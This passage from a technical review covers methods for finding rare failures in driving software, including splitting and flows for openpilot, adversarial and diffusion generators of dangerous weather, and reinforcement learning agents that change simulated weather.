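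Step 5 keeps the estimate tied to ordinary driving. Without it, the population would increasingly consist of copies of the same few drives, and if the step did not favour likely settings, the population would drift towards bizarre ones. Discarding a larger fraction δ of the drives per round means fewer rounds and more simulations that can run in parallel, but it also makes each factor smaller and harder to estimate.

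Cross-entropy search has to fit a distribution of a chosen shape to the dangerous settings. In the earlier invented example, that shape was a single peak, which fell between low sun and deep night. Splitting would instead keep the dangerous drives themselves and try settings close to each one.

Norden and colleagues also objected that cross-entropy search, unlike splitting, weights drives by likelihood ratios, which become numerically unstable when there are many variables. Suppose the search distribution and the base distribution differ by only 5% in each of 426 independent variables. If all the differences point the same way, the weight of a single drive is 1.05^426, or about a billion.

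The researchers also cite mathematical results in favour of splitting. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, p, with a relative variance that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas the relative variance of random sampling grows with 1/p. If failures become 100 times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the relative variance grows a hundredfold for random sampling and by 50% for splitting, though the splitting search also needs 50% more rounds.

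Despite these results, a search of practical size may miss some kinds of failure. If none of the first drives falls near a dangerous region, or if the search discards all the nearby ones early, the small changes in step 5 may never reach it. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of drives and the method of changing the settings limit which failures the search finds.

### How many drives the search saved

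To compare splitting with random sampling, Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 initial drives and used the same total number of drives for random sampling. For a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten. The advantage disappeared at a threshold of about 0.8 seconds, where the event occurs in roughly one drive in 1,000, and random sampling was more precise for more common events.

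The researchers then fitted a normalizing flow, a kind of trainable probability distribution, to the failures that splitting had found, and drew new drives from it. These drives included about 1,000 times as many failures with a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as random sampling produced. For all events with a time to collision below 1 second, the variance of the estimate was about 100 times smaller, so random sampling would have needed about 100 times as many drives for the same precision. At that ratio, estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% would take about 10,000 drives instead of a million.

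This saving is much larger than the 2- to 20-fold speed-up that O'Kelly and colleagues claimed in 2018. The comparison with random sampling is also fairer, because the researchers gave random sampling as many drives as splitting and the flow used together. However, the flow can learn only from failures that splitting found, so a low variance doesn't show that it has covered all possible failures.

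### One failure in 1,250 miles

Openpilot failed in about one in 10,000 simulated drives. At an average of 20 metres per second, a ten-second drive covers 200 metres, so 10,000 drives cover 2,000 km, or 1,243 miles. Norden and colleagues round this to about one failure per 1,250 miles.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure is less precise than it looks. The researchers checked their search against about 160,000 random drives, which would have included only about 16 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With so few failures, chance alone could put the reference rate anywhere between about one failure in 800 miles and one in 2,400.

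The study's result also does not show how often openpilot's customers crash. The simulated car had no driver who could brake, and the researchers left out the monitoring system that disengages openpilot when the driver looks away. Every drive had five other vehicles nearby, while real highway driving includes long empty stretches. The study also chose each vehicle's starting position and speed separately, so a drive could start with openpilot closing fast on a car just ahead in its lane. If openpilot had already been in control, it might have slowed down long before getting that close.

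The only public figures available for comparison were rates of disengagement, when a human takes over from the software. Comma AI claimed one per hour in 2018, or one every 45 miles at the simulated speed. Among companies developing driverless cars, the rates ranged from one per 1,000 miles for Nuro to one per 11,000 miles for Waymo. Norden and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison because each company decides what counts as a disengagement. A driver may also take over long before the time to collision reaches 0.1 seconds, so disengagements should be more common than failures in the simulator.

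Most cars running openpilot also used their built-in radar to detect vehicles ahead, but CARLA had no radar model in 2019. This pushes the estimate in the other direction, because, as Norden and colleagues note, a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. CARLA had a radar model by 2022, when Saoudi and colleagues compared simulators.

### Failures in sunlight and in rain

Norden and colleagues looked for patterns among the failures using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data points differ most. They used it to reduce the settings of each failed drive to two numbers. When plotted, the failures formed four visible clusters.

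The first axis mainly separated sunlight from rain. The second mainly separated drives where the vehicles had similar speeds from drives where their speeds differed widely. The four clusters are the combinations of these conditions. Crashes were glancing when speeds were similar and hard when they differed widely. In one example, direct sunlight on the camera kept openpilot from detecting a blue car ahead, and openpilot rear-ended it. In another, openpilot misjudged the edges of its lane in rain.

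It is striking that weather came out on the first axis, since it accounts for only 4 of the 426 variables. But part of the pattern comes from the base distribution. Cloudiness never falls between 30 and 60 in any drive, and rain follows cloudiness. Harmless drives would therefore also divide into clear and overcast groups, so the clusters alone don't show that the weather caused the failures. The vision system's outputs are better evidence, because they showed high uncertainty about vehicles ahead and lane boundaries in direct sun and in heavy rain. The study doesn't include a comparison with the failure rate in mild, dry weather, which would have settled the matter.

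Norden and colleagues also report that the median likelihood of the rain failures was twice that of the direct-sun failures. The medians show how likely a typical failure is in each condition, but do not measure how many kinds of drive fail. Direct-sun failures would still be more common overall than rain failures if they covered three times as wide a range of settings.

The ratio also depends on how often it rains in the base distribution. If rain fell in 10% of ordinary drives instead of 42%, and all the direct-sun failures happened without rain, each rain failure would be about a quarter as likely as before and each direct-sun failure about one and a half times as likely. The order would then reverse with no change to the driving software, and a typical direct-sun failure would be about three times as likely as a typical rain failure.

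The estimated likelihood of direct-sun failures is also unreliable because the study varied only the sun's height, while glare in a camera also depends on the sun's compass direction. On a road with one bend, a different fixed direction could have produced many more glare failures, or hardly any. The finding that rain failures are twice as likely therefore applies to this road and this invented climate, and gives little guidance on which weather real openpilot owners should worry about more.

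### From perception to planning

Norden and colleagues blame the vision system for most of the failures. They recommend improving it for bad weather and making openpilot drive more conservatively when its perception is highly uncertain.

When glare erases a lane marking from the camera image, no perception system can locate it with certainty, so the system should report a wide margin of error. A cautious planner would respond by slowing the car or alerting the driver. If the planner instead treats the best guess as exact, the car may follow a lane that isn't there, and training the perception system on more images of rain and glare would not correct the planner's error.

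The search records only the settings and score of each drive, so it could not have traced the failures to the vision system. The researchers could trace them because Comma AI publishes openpilot's source code.

A later study, *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), found a rule in openpilot that can cause a crash when the camera system is uncertain. The researchers tested version 0.8.5 in CARLA, this time with simulated radar. They looked for crashes in which one sensor was right and openpilot relied on the other. Their search created new scenarios by combining and altering those that had come closest to such a crash. It varied the weather, the lighting and the movements of six other vehicles.

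Above roughly walking pace, openpilot treated the road as clear if the camera system's confidence that there was a vehicle ahead was 50% or less, whatever the radar measured. In one drive, a car collided with another and blocked the road. The radar located the blocking car accurately, but the camera system's confidence was 49.9%, so openpilot kept going and hit it. When the researchers reran the drive with openpilot using the radar's measurement, it did not hit the car.

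Zhong and colleagues found more than 150 errors of this type across openpilot's own rule and an alternative from the software company MathWorks. They then wrote a modified rule that gave the radar more weight and checked for vehicles moving into the lane. It prevented 110 of the 130 distinct crashes found under openpilot's own rule.

This makes it less likely that radar would have prevented many of the 2019 crashes. If the 2019 version had the same rule, it would have ignored a car that the camera system barely recognised in glare, even when the radar detected it. Radar would still have helped where the camera system recognised the car ahead but misjudged its distance, because openpilot used the matching radar measurement in those cases.

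### Openpilot since 2019

A test with a physical car suggests that CARLA's virtual cars may respond too well. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a Toyota RAV4 on rollers and let a later version of openpilot drive it, using images from CARLA and no radar. The wheels' measured speed and steering angle determined where the virtual car went. Openpilot had to stop from 30 mph behind a stationary vehicle.

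Many of these runs ended in a collision or near-collision. When Beck and colleagues repeated them with CARLA's simulated car physics instead of the Toyota, they saw little sign of danger. Norden and colleagues used CARLA's physics throughout, so their failure rate may be too low.

The results for sunlight also differ from those of 2019. Openpilot stopped most safely when the sun was low and directly above the stationary vehicle, while night drives towards a black saloon car ended in collisions. Openpilot did better when it underestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, and glare from straight ahead caused it to do so. Beck and colleagues could not explain this effect. The tests had five runs for each combination of weather and vehicle, all at one low speed, so they don't overturn the 2019 finding, but they show that glare does not always make openpilot less safe.

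They then varied the sun's height and direction over 333 runs, in which the virtual car repeated one recorded path and openpilot only estimated distances. The estimates were worst when the sun was behind the car and to its right. The researchers concluded that sun from this direction cast the shadows of roadside pillars across the view. The 2019 search could not have looked for this effect because it never changed the sun's direction. They also varied the fog over another 95 runs in rain. Openpilot began to overestimate distances at a fog density of about 40, and the researchers estimated that the real car would crash above about 60.

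Neither of the later studies estimated how often openpilot fails in ordinary driving, and its design has since changed. According to the Comma AI blog post *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the neural network previously predicted the path a human would take, and a separate planner worked out how to follow it. The new network learns to plan directly. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is trained in simulators built from recordings of real driving. For speed and braking, however, only an optional "Experimental Mode" replaces the old planner, according to the release notes, *0.10.0 Release* (2025).

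## From 2020: Generators trained to reproduce failing conditions

Norden and colleagues used splitting to find openpilot's failures, then trained a model to produce more drives like them. Other researchers have based the whole search on such a model, called a generator, which learns to reproduce the settings of failed tests. The tester then simulates the generator's new settings, because only a simulation can show whether they also cause failures.

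A generator of failing conditions takes the place of the search distribution q. The two motorway studies used imitation differently, in networks that copied human drivers and were part of the base distribution p.

Cross-entropy search also fits a distribution to the worst drives, but the tester chooses the distribution's shape beforehand. A neural network can represent a distribution with several peaks and settings that are dangerous only in combination, like the cloudy mornings and clear afternoons that caused problems for TaxiNet. But it takes longer to train, and the tester can't summarize the result with a mean and a deviation.

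In the strict sense, imitation learning trains a policy to choose the action an expert would take in each situation. For weather, the training examples would be recordings of an expert changing the sun or rain during drives. None of the generators below works this way, because they produce all the conditions of a test before it begins.

### The 2020 adversarial network

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a vector of settings. The discriminator D takes a vector x and estimates the probability that it is one of the failing examples and not the generator's work. Training pushes the two in opposite directions on the same quantity:

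min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average, over the examples in the first term and over random z in the second. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many vectors uniformly at random, test the system on each and record its score.
2. Keep the 100 vectors with the lowest scores.
3. Train D to separate these 100 from the generator's output, and train G to produce vectors that D cannot separate from them.
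4. Sample new vectors from G, test the system on them and count the failures.

The simulator and the system under test remain closed boxes throughout. Hamdi and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, of which only two involved lighting or weather:

| Task | Settings varied | Lighting or weather | Random tests | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in rendered images | Camera distance and angles, angles of the lamp, colour of the object | Angles of the lamp | 20,000 for each of 12 kinds of object | Confidence in the right answer of 0.3 or less |
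| Drone racing | Three to five points that shape the track | None | 1,000 | At most 70% of gates passed |
| Driving in CARLA | Camera height, camera tilt, weather preset | Weather preset | 1,000 | At most three of five routes completed |

The object detector was YOLOv3, a widely used neural network. The CARLA system was a single network that steered from camera images. Testing it on one vector took 15 minutes, so 1,000 vectors would take more than ten days on one machine.

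Weather was the least important of the three CARLA settings. The driving network had trained in several kinds of weather but always with the camera in the same place, and small changes in the camera's height or tilt made it fail. The CARLA results are therefore mostly evidence about camera mounting, though they also suggest that a system performs better across weather conditions when its training has included varied weather. The test could not have isolated the effect of glare or rain, because each weather preset fixes the sun, cloud and rain together.

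### High failure rates and low variety

A longer version of the paper, *SADA* (2018), also reports how much each method's vectors varied. The table gives the failure rate on three CARLA tasks, with the average standard deviation of the settings in brackets. Each setting runs from −1 to 1, so settings spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of 0.58.

| Method | Straight road | One turn | Full route |
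|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8% (0.194) | 18% (0.623) | 48% (0.572) |
| One normal distribution | 54% (0.087) | 30% (0.528) | 64% (0.439) |
| Mixture of ten normal distributions | 90% (0.131) | 72% (0.541) | 98% (0.571) |
| Gaussian process regression | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.268) | 100% (0.700) |
| Adversarial network | 100% (0.048) | 98% (0.104) | 98% (0.137) |
| Adversarial network with boosting | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.001) | 100% (0.058) |

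Boosting adds the generator's own vectors to the pool, selects the worst 100 again and trains a new generator on them. With boosting, every generated vector caused a failure. But on the task with one turn, the standard deviation was 0.001, so the vectors were nearly identical. A tester could get the same failure rate by finding one bad vector and repeating it.

Gaussian process regression, a simpler method, learns to predict the score from the settings. The tester then draws random vectors and keeps those with the lowest predicted scores. This method also reached a 100% failure rate on all three tasks, with far more variety than the adversarial network on two of them. However, it had the advantage of learning from all 1,000 scores, while the network learned only from the worst 100 vectors. The mixture of ten normal distributions learned from the same 100 vectors as the network. On the full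 route, it matched the network's failure rate with four times the spread.

The adversarial network did better on the tasks with more settings. For object detection, which had eight, it raised the average failure rate from 46% under random sampling to 74.5%, or 80.5% with boosting. Gaussian process regression reached 45% and the mixture 49%. On the most complex drone tracks, the boosted network reached 92%, compared with 44% for regression. The network's vectors were again very similar, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for these tracks and 0.1 for object detection. Hamdi and colleagues checked for this problem by confirming that the standard deviation was not zero, which is a weak test.

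The object detection tests show more about lighting, because the search controlled the lamp directly. Lamp angles that made the object reflect the most light also made the detector fail more often. But some of these failures depended on how detailed the model of the object was. In a separate test that varied only the camera and lamp angles, the generator found angles at which the detector missed a roughly modelled car 96% of the time. At the same angles, the detector never missed a detailed model of a car, although it missed that model 26% of the time at random angles. Angles learned from the detailed car, however, made the detector miss the rough one 90% of the time.

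The researchers also photographed a toy motorbike under a desk lamp, placing the camera and lamp according to the generator's output. The detector failed on 21% of these photographs, compared with 4.3% of photographs taken from random viewpoints. Some of what the generator had learned therefore held for real images, though the failure rate was far lower than in rendered images.

### A flow that gives the probability of each drive

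An adversarial network generates vectors but does not provide q(x), the probability density of generating each one. Importance sampling weights every failure by p(x)/q(x), so the network is unsuitable for estimating a failure rate this way. The normalizing flow that Norden and colleagues fitted to openpilot's failures provides q(x).

A flow draws a random vector z from a standard normal distribution and passes it through a series of invertible functions, which together form a map x = g(z). Where the map stretches the space of settings, it spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so the density falls. Where the map compresses the space, the density rises. This gives

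q(x) = n(z) / |det J(z)|, with z = g⁻¹(x),

where n is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The determinant of J measures how much g stretches a small volume around z.

If the sun's altitude is the only setting and g(z) = 9 + 4z, the flow produces a normal distribution with a mean of 9 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. At 9 degrees, z is 0 and the slope of g is 4, so the density is 0.399/4, or about 0.1 per degree. A curved map can represent two dangerous regions. If g rises slowly for most negative values of z, steeply near zero and slowly again for most positive values, the samples cluster in two places, such as deep night and low sun. A few still fall between them because a continuous map cannot leave a complete gap.

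Training adjusts the functions to make the known failures as probable as possible. In the openpilot study, about one in 10,000 random drives failed, so the flow's 1,000-fold gain implies that about one in ten of its drives failed.

The flow's one in ten is hard to compare with the adversarial network's 98 to 100% because the tasks differ greatly. The flow had to represent 426 variables instead of three, and its failures were thousands of times rarer. Norden and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted a precise estimate of the failure rate, and a generator that repeated a single crash would have been useless for this.

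### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Both methods need a supply of failures before training can start. Random sampling can supply them when a system fails in 10% of tests, but not when it fails once in a million. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains the generator and looks for failures in the same loop.

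Delecki and colleagues' generator is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to each example in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. The trained network then turns pure noise into new examples. Delecki and colleagues also give the network a target safety score, so a tester can ask for a drive with a time to collision of, say, 2 seconds.

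The loop works as follows:

1. Draw vectors from the base distribution, simulate them and record their scores.
2. Set a threshold at the score that separates the most dangerous share α from the rest, but never below the failure threshold γ. In most of the experiments α was 0.5.
3. Train the diffusion model on vectors paired with their scores.
4. Pick target scores evenly between γ and the current threshold, and have the model generate a vector for each.
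5. Simulate these vectors to get their true scores, and use those to set a new threshold as in step 2.
6. Add the new vectors to all the earlier ones, and retrain the model on those that score below the previous threshold.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches γ.

Cross-entropy search also tightens a threshold each round, but its standard form fits each new distribution only to the latest draws, while this method keeps using the older data. The target scores also keep the model from having to generate only failures when its training data contain hardly any. In a test with two variables, the loop needed four rounds with target scores and eight without them.

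The loop never weights the generated vectors by likelihood ratios, so an error in one round can affect the next. Delecki and colleagues checked the result against true failures from very large random samples. A simulated moon lander missed its landing pad only about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting 1,000 true failures took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

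They compared their method with cross-entropy search, which used a mixture of two normal distributions, and with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent picks the disturbance at each moment. They gave all three methods the same number of simulations. "Coverage" is the share of true failures with at least one generated run close to them.

| Problem | Method | Failure rate | Coverage |
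|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, 400 variables | Diffusion | 67% | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
| F-16 ground avoidance, 1,200 variables | Diffusion | 69% | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

On the moon lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but covered only 3% of the true failures, because it had learned to repeat one kind of miss. The 2020 adversarial network may have had the same fault, but its tests did not measure coverage and so could not have revealed it.

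The diffusion model took longer to run than cross-entropy search, at 7.6 hours versus 0.7 on the F-16 problem. The study did not include splitting, the method that had worked on openpilot, so it doesn't show whether splitting or the diffusion model is better.

None of the five test problems involved weather. The only driving problem had two cars at a junction, where the method varied 96 errors in the measured position and speed of the other car. A weather search with ten settings would have far fewer variables, but each drive would take longer to simulate. The junction problem used 100,000 simulations, which would take one machine months in CARLA.

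Members of the same Stanford group have since made the generator easier to reuse. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that takes the starting positions of traffic at a four-way junction and generates failures for those positions. The model needs no outside data set, but it too generates traffic situations, not weather.

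### A diffusion model for extreme weather

Tu (2026), in *Risk-aware diffusion model for generating extreme weather scenarios and safety evaluation*, applied diffusion to weather itself. The generator starts from records of Chinese weather stations, so unlike the climate in the openpilot study, its examples are real weather. Each record has 13 numbers. The table shows which of them have a counterpart among the settings that CARLA accepts:

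| Weather station measurements | Closest CARLA setting |
|---|---|
| Precipitation over the past three hours | Precipitation |
| Maximum wind speed, two-minute average wind speed | Wind intensity |
| Direction of the maximum wind, two-minute average wind direction | None |
| Air pressure: current, at sea level, maximum, minimum | None |
| Air temperature: current, maximum, minimum | None |
| Relative humidity | None |

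In each round of the search, the diffusion model generates a batch of weather vectors, and a random forest, a predictor made of 100 decision trees, estimates the risk of each. SafeBench, a testing platform built on CARLA, then runs drives under the riskiest ones. Each vector gets a risk score that combines the collision rate with the share of the route completed. The search then retrains the predictor and the generator on these scores for the next round. A round takes about three hours on one graphics card, and Tu does not state how many rounds the experiments used.

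Training minimizes the sum of three terms: the error in removing noise, a penalty for physically impossible values, and the negative of the predicted risk. It is unclear how the third term can work, because neural networks learn by following the slope of such a sum, and the risk prediction comes from a random forest, whose output is flat between sudden jumps and gives no slope to follow. The accompanying code may solve this another way, since its description mentions training data weighted by risk. The paper also describes the network inconsistently, as a U-Net with attention (a fairly elaborate design) in one place and as a simple two-layer network in another.

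According to the random forest, 85% of the generated vectors had a risk above 0.6, compared with 2.5% for the baseline. Since training aimed to raise this same prediction, the figure is weak evidence of danger. The collision rates in simulation are better evidence. Tu tested three driving policies, each trained with a different reinforcement learning method:

| Driving policy | Baseline weather | Ordinary diffusion model | Risk-aware diffusion model |
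|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 11.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| SAC | 8.5% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| PPO | 8.2% | 16.8% | 24.7% |

Collisions were about 2.5 to 3 times as common as with baseline weather. The results have no margins of error, but the three generators ranked in the same order for every policy.

### From weather records to simulator settings

The rise in collisions is hard to explain from the inputs. In CARLA, darkness, low sun, fog and rain degrade the camera image, but only rain is among the 13 measurements. Yet Tu shows CARLA images of glare at sunset, heavy fog at dusk and rain at night. Something must have set the sun and fog for these scenes, but the paper gives no formula for it and says only that the platform loads the data from configuration files. Elsewhere, the paper refers to fog density as part of the weather vector, which contradicts the list of 13.

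Average humidity fell from 86% in the baseline to 71% in the risk-aware model. A tester could derive fog from humidity, since fog forms in nearly saturated air, but then the model should have moved towards higher humidity. A tester also could not work out the sun's height from pressure, temperature and wind without at least the date, time and place.

The model moved furthest towards strong wind. Its average maximum wind speed was 35 metres per second, which is hurricane force, compared with 14 in the baseline. Tu says that strong wind pushes vehicles sideways and that rain reduces tyre grip, but CARLA's weather settings have neither effect because they are only visual, according to CARLA's *1st. World and client*. Rain could have lengthened braking distances only if separate code had lowered the friction, and Tu describes no such code.

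The paper also leaves unclear whether the driving policies used camera images. It describes the state of a drive by the position, speed and heading of the vehicles. If the policies received only these quantities, CARLA's weather could not have changed their driving. But their driving did change. Average speed fell from about 24 to 19 km/h as collisions rose. Hidden changes to the sun and fog would explain this if the policies used images, but so would a difference in routes or traffic between the runs.

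The study therefore gives some evidence that repeated feedback can raise collision rates, but little evidence about which weather is dangerous. To find that out, a tester would need the rule that turns the 13 numbers into CARLA settings. The tester could also repeat the drives with the same routes and traffic, changing only the wind. If collisions still rose, something other than the simulated weather would have to be the cause.

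### Failures missing from the examples

All these generators depend on the failures in their training data. If one kind of failure occurs in 0.1% of the possible settings, a first sample of 1,000 random settings has a 37% chance of missing it. The generator then has no example of it, and training for longer won't help.

Selecting only the worst cases makes this problem more severe. In the 2020 study, about 460 of the 1,000 random vectors caused failures on the full CARLA route, and the researchers kept 100 of them. For object detection, they kept 100 of about 7,400 failures, on average, for each kind of object. Hamdi and colleagues argue that their generator learns the full range of failures as the number of examples grows without limit, but they fixed that number at 100 in their experiments.

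The researchers' boosting probably narrowed the range further. *SADA* explains that, to save simulations, they tested only a few of the generator's vectors and entered each one five times in the new pool. If those vectors had the lowest scores, the next 100 examples could contain as few as 20 different vectors. This would explain why the spread on the task with one turn fell from 0.104 to 0.001.

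Norden and colleagues handled the problem by searching with splitting before they trained the flow, which added failures missing from the first sample. Delecki and colleagues instead have the generator produce near misses as well as failures, and they keep the results of every round. This works well, but on their simplest problem, with two variables and two separate regions of failure, about 16% of the true failures had no generated example close to them.

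Tu's feedback rounds add simulations only of the weather that the random forest already predicts is most dangerous. If the forest wrongly predicts that low sun is safe, the search will not simulate it and the error will remain. Reserving part of each round for randomly chosen weather would correct such errors over time, but would use some simulations on drives that end safely.

Testers also need to check whether a generator has missed some causes of failure. Coverage is the better measure for this, because the failure rate can't reveal what was missed, and a wide spread of settings shows that the weather varies but not that the causes of failure do. However, measuring coverage requires a large random sample of true failures. For the moon lander, collecting that sample took 20,000 times as many simulations as the diffusion method. In CARLA, it would be practical only for systems that fail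 often.

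## 2020–2024: Reinforcement learning agents that set the weather

The generators fix all the conditions of a test before the drive begins, and any weather they set stays the same until the end. From 2020, researchers also tried reinforcement learning agents that change the conditions while the vehicle is moving. Such an agent might start a drive in clear air and add fog as the vehicle approaches a junction.

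### Why the timing of a change can matter

Some failures can occur only when the weather changes during a drive. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier braking example drives at 100 km/h in clear air and at 50 km/h in fog. In constant clear air, its software recognises a stationary car at 60 metres, and the vehicle needs 56 metres to stop. In constant fog, it recognises the car at 30 metres and needs 14 to stop, so a search over constant weather would find no failure.

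If the fog appears suddenly when the vehicle is 70 metres from the stationary car and travelling at 100 km/h, the vehicle covers another 40 metres in 1.4 seconds before it recognises the car. Unless it has already braked hard because of the fog, it cannot stop in the remaining 30 metres.

The earlier methods could look for such a case by treating the whole sequence of changes as one vector. Five settings over 20 steps make 100 numbers, fewer than splitting and the diffusion model have handled in other problems. But a sequence chosen beforehand cannot react to the drive, so if the vehicle brakes a second early, the fog still comes at the planned moment. An agent's policy picks each change from what the agent observes at the time, so it can adjust the fog's timing to the vehicle's movements. A tester can also run the same policy on a new road, whereas a sequence tuned to one junction would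 probably mistime the fog at another.

Changing the weather during the drive also has drawbacks. If a vehicle crashes after passing through rain, dusk and then fog, it is unclear which of them contributed. Estimating a failure rate would require a base distribution over whole sequences of weather, including how fast fog forms. The agent must also learn when to act from rewards that may come many steps later.

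### State, action and reward

At each step a weather agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is high if the system under test does badly. The state might be the current weather settings and the vehicle's speed, or an image from its camera. The action changes the settings, so the vector x becomes x + a, cut off at the ends of each setting's range. The agent learns to maximize the sum

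r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where the discount β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With β at 0.9, a crash worth 10 that lies five steps ahead adds 5.9 to the value of the current action.

The agent's total reward differs from the safety score in the earlier searches, which usually measures only the most dangerous moment of a drive. The agent receives a reward at every step, so under some reward formulas a long stretch of mild danger can add up to more reward than a crash.

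Deep Q-learning, the method of two of the agents below, picks from a finite list of actions, so the designer has to divide rain into levels such as light and heavy. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

r + β · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. If thickening the fog earns nothing at once but leads to a state whose best action is worth 8, the target is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. Over many drives, the value of a crash spreads back to the changes that prepared it.

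Actor-critic methods suit settings that vary continuously. The actor network outputs the size of each change, and the critic network estimates how much reward will follow.

### The 2020 proposal

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating a simulator's settings as an agent's actions. They knew of no earlier study that had used reinforcement learning in a simulator to make an existing autonomous vehicle crash. They tested Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system, which combines cameras with lidar and radar. The tests ran in LG's SVL simulator on a copy of a street in Sunnyvale, California.

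Apollo and one other vehicle approached a crossroads from opposite sides. At each step, an actor-critic agent could change the time of day, the rain, the fog and the wetness of the road, as well as the other vehicle's position and velocity. The agent received a reward of 100 for a collision and otherwise 1 divided by the time to collision, so a step with a time to collision of 2 seconds earned 0.5.

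Cho and Behl calculate time to collision by dividing the distance between the vehicles by the difference between their speeds. This may fail for head-on approaches, because the paper does not specify that speeds in opposite directions have opposite signs. Without opposite signs, two cars driving straight at each other at 10 metres per second would have a speed difference of zero, so their time to collision would be infinite and the reward zero.

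The agent learned to set the fog to its maximum. Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped mid-drive, without a collision. Cho and Behl thought stopping was a logically correct response, though a sudden stop could cause another vehicle to hit the car. In a second experiment, the agent controlled only the other vehicle's velocity, which could be negative. The agent let that vehicle clear Apollo's path, waited until Apollo was right behind it, and reversed it into Apollo.

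The only crash came from the experiment in which the agent could not change the weather. Cho and Behl did not compare either agent with random choices or report how many drives succeeded, so the study doesn't show that learning helped. A tester would also try an extreme like maximum fog by hand. The study did show that the set-up could work, but training was slow because Apollo needed camera images, which had to be rendered for every drive.

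### DeepCollision

In 2022 Chengjie Lu and colleagues published a more systematic attempt to make the same driving system fail in the same simulator. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, *DeepCollision* uses a deep Q-learning agent that chooses among 52 commands to change the vehicle's surroundings, including the weather and time of day. One command, for example, sets the rain to "light". The agent's state has twelve numbers, which include the rain, fog, wetness, time of day, traffic signal, and the vehicle's position, rotation and speed.

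Each command takes effect at once, and the vehicle then drives for a fixed period before the agent chooses again. The drive continues after a collision and ends only when the vehicle reaches its destination or can't move for some time. The project reports that DeepCollision beat both baselines, random choice and a greedy strategy.

*DeepQTest*, the group's follow-up study (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023), reports that DeepCollision's reward depends on the probability of a collision. The group replayed DeepCollision's drives and found that some collisions followed changes that could not happen on a real road. In one, the time jumped from midday to 8 pm, and Apollo hit a pedestrian ahead. In another, a sunny scene instantly turned foggy, and Apollo hit the vehicle in front. These failures involve timing, like the one in the invented example above, but they don't show whether Apollo would fail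 if the light or fog changed at a natural pace.

### DeepQTest and recorded weather

Lu and colleagues responded by no longer letting the agent set the weather. DeepQTest replays historical weather from OpenWeather, an online database, and its agent controls the rest of the scene, for instance by adding pedestrians, vehicles or traffic cones.

To replay recorded weather, DeepQTest looks up the record for a city's coordinates, a date and an hour. It keeps cloud, rain, fog and wetness, the four quantities that SVL can show, and converts each to the simulator's scale of 0 to 1. Cloud is easy to convert because both the record and the simulator measure it as the share of the sky covered. Rain and fog are harder because a rainfall in millimetres, for example, has no fixed equivalent on that scale.

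The study used four records from San Francisco: heavy rain at 8 am and 8 pm on 7 August 2021, and clear sky at the same hours on 24 July. The hours may be wrong. In its example of the time format that OpenWeather requires, the paper converts 8 pm on 7 August to the timestamp for noon Greenwich Mean Time, which is 8 pm in China but 5 am in San Francisco. If the experiments used the same conversion, the simulated sky and the recorded weather came from different times of day.

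Lu and colleagues also used OpenWeather's records to set limits on how fast weather can realistically change. The last column shows how long a change across the whole scale would take at the fastest permitted rate:

| Quantity | Largest realistic change in an hour | Time from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 25% of the scale | 4 hours |
| Rain | 20% | 5 hours |
| Fog | 10% | 10 hours |
| Wetness | 5% | 20 hours |

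The time of day could advance no faster than the simulation's own clock.

Some of these limits are too strict. A downpour soaks a dry road within minutes, but under the limit this would take 20 hours. A test that breaks a limit may therefore still be realistic.

The limits keep the weather practically constant during a drive. The average collision came after about 10.6 seconds, and in that time the rain could change by at most 0.06% of the scale. This makes DeepQTest more realistic, but it means the method does not search for failures caused by sudden weather changes. It also does not search over weather itself, since a person chose the four records.

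### Three rewards and what they found

DeepQTest's agent observes a camera image, a view from above built from lidar, and measurements of the vehicle's motion. It picks one of 142 commands, lets Apollo drive for 3 seconds and then receives its reward. Lu and colleagues compared three formulas. The main one uses the shortest time to collision during those 3 seconds. The agent loses 1 if it is above 7 seconds, and otherwise earns

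−ln(time to collision / 7),

after a rescaling of both times that leaves the ratio unchanged if the shortest possible time is zero. At 3.5 seconds the reward is 0.7, at 0.7 seconds it is 2.3, and at 0.07 seconds it is 4.6. The second formula treats distance to obstacles in the same way, with a limit of 10 metres. The third rewards jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, once it reaches 5 metres per second cubed, because high jerk makes passengers uncomfortable.

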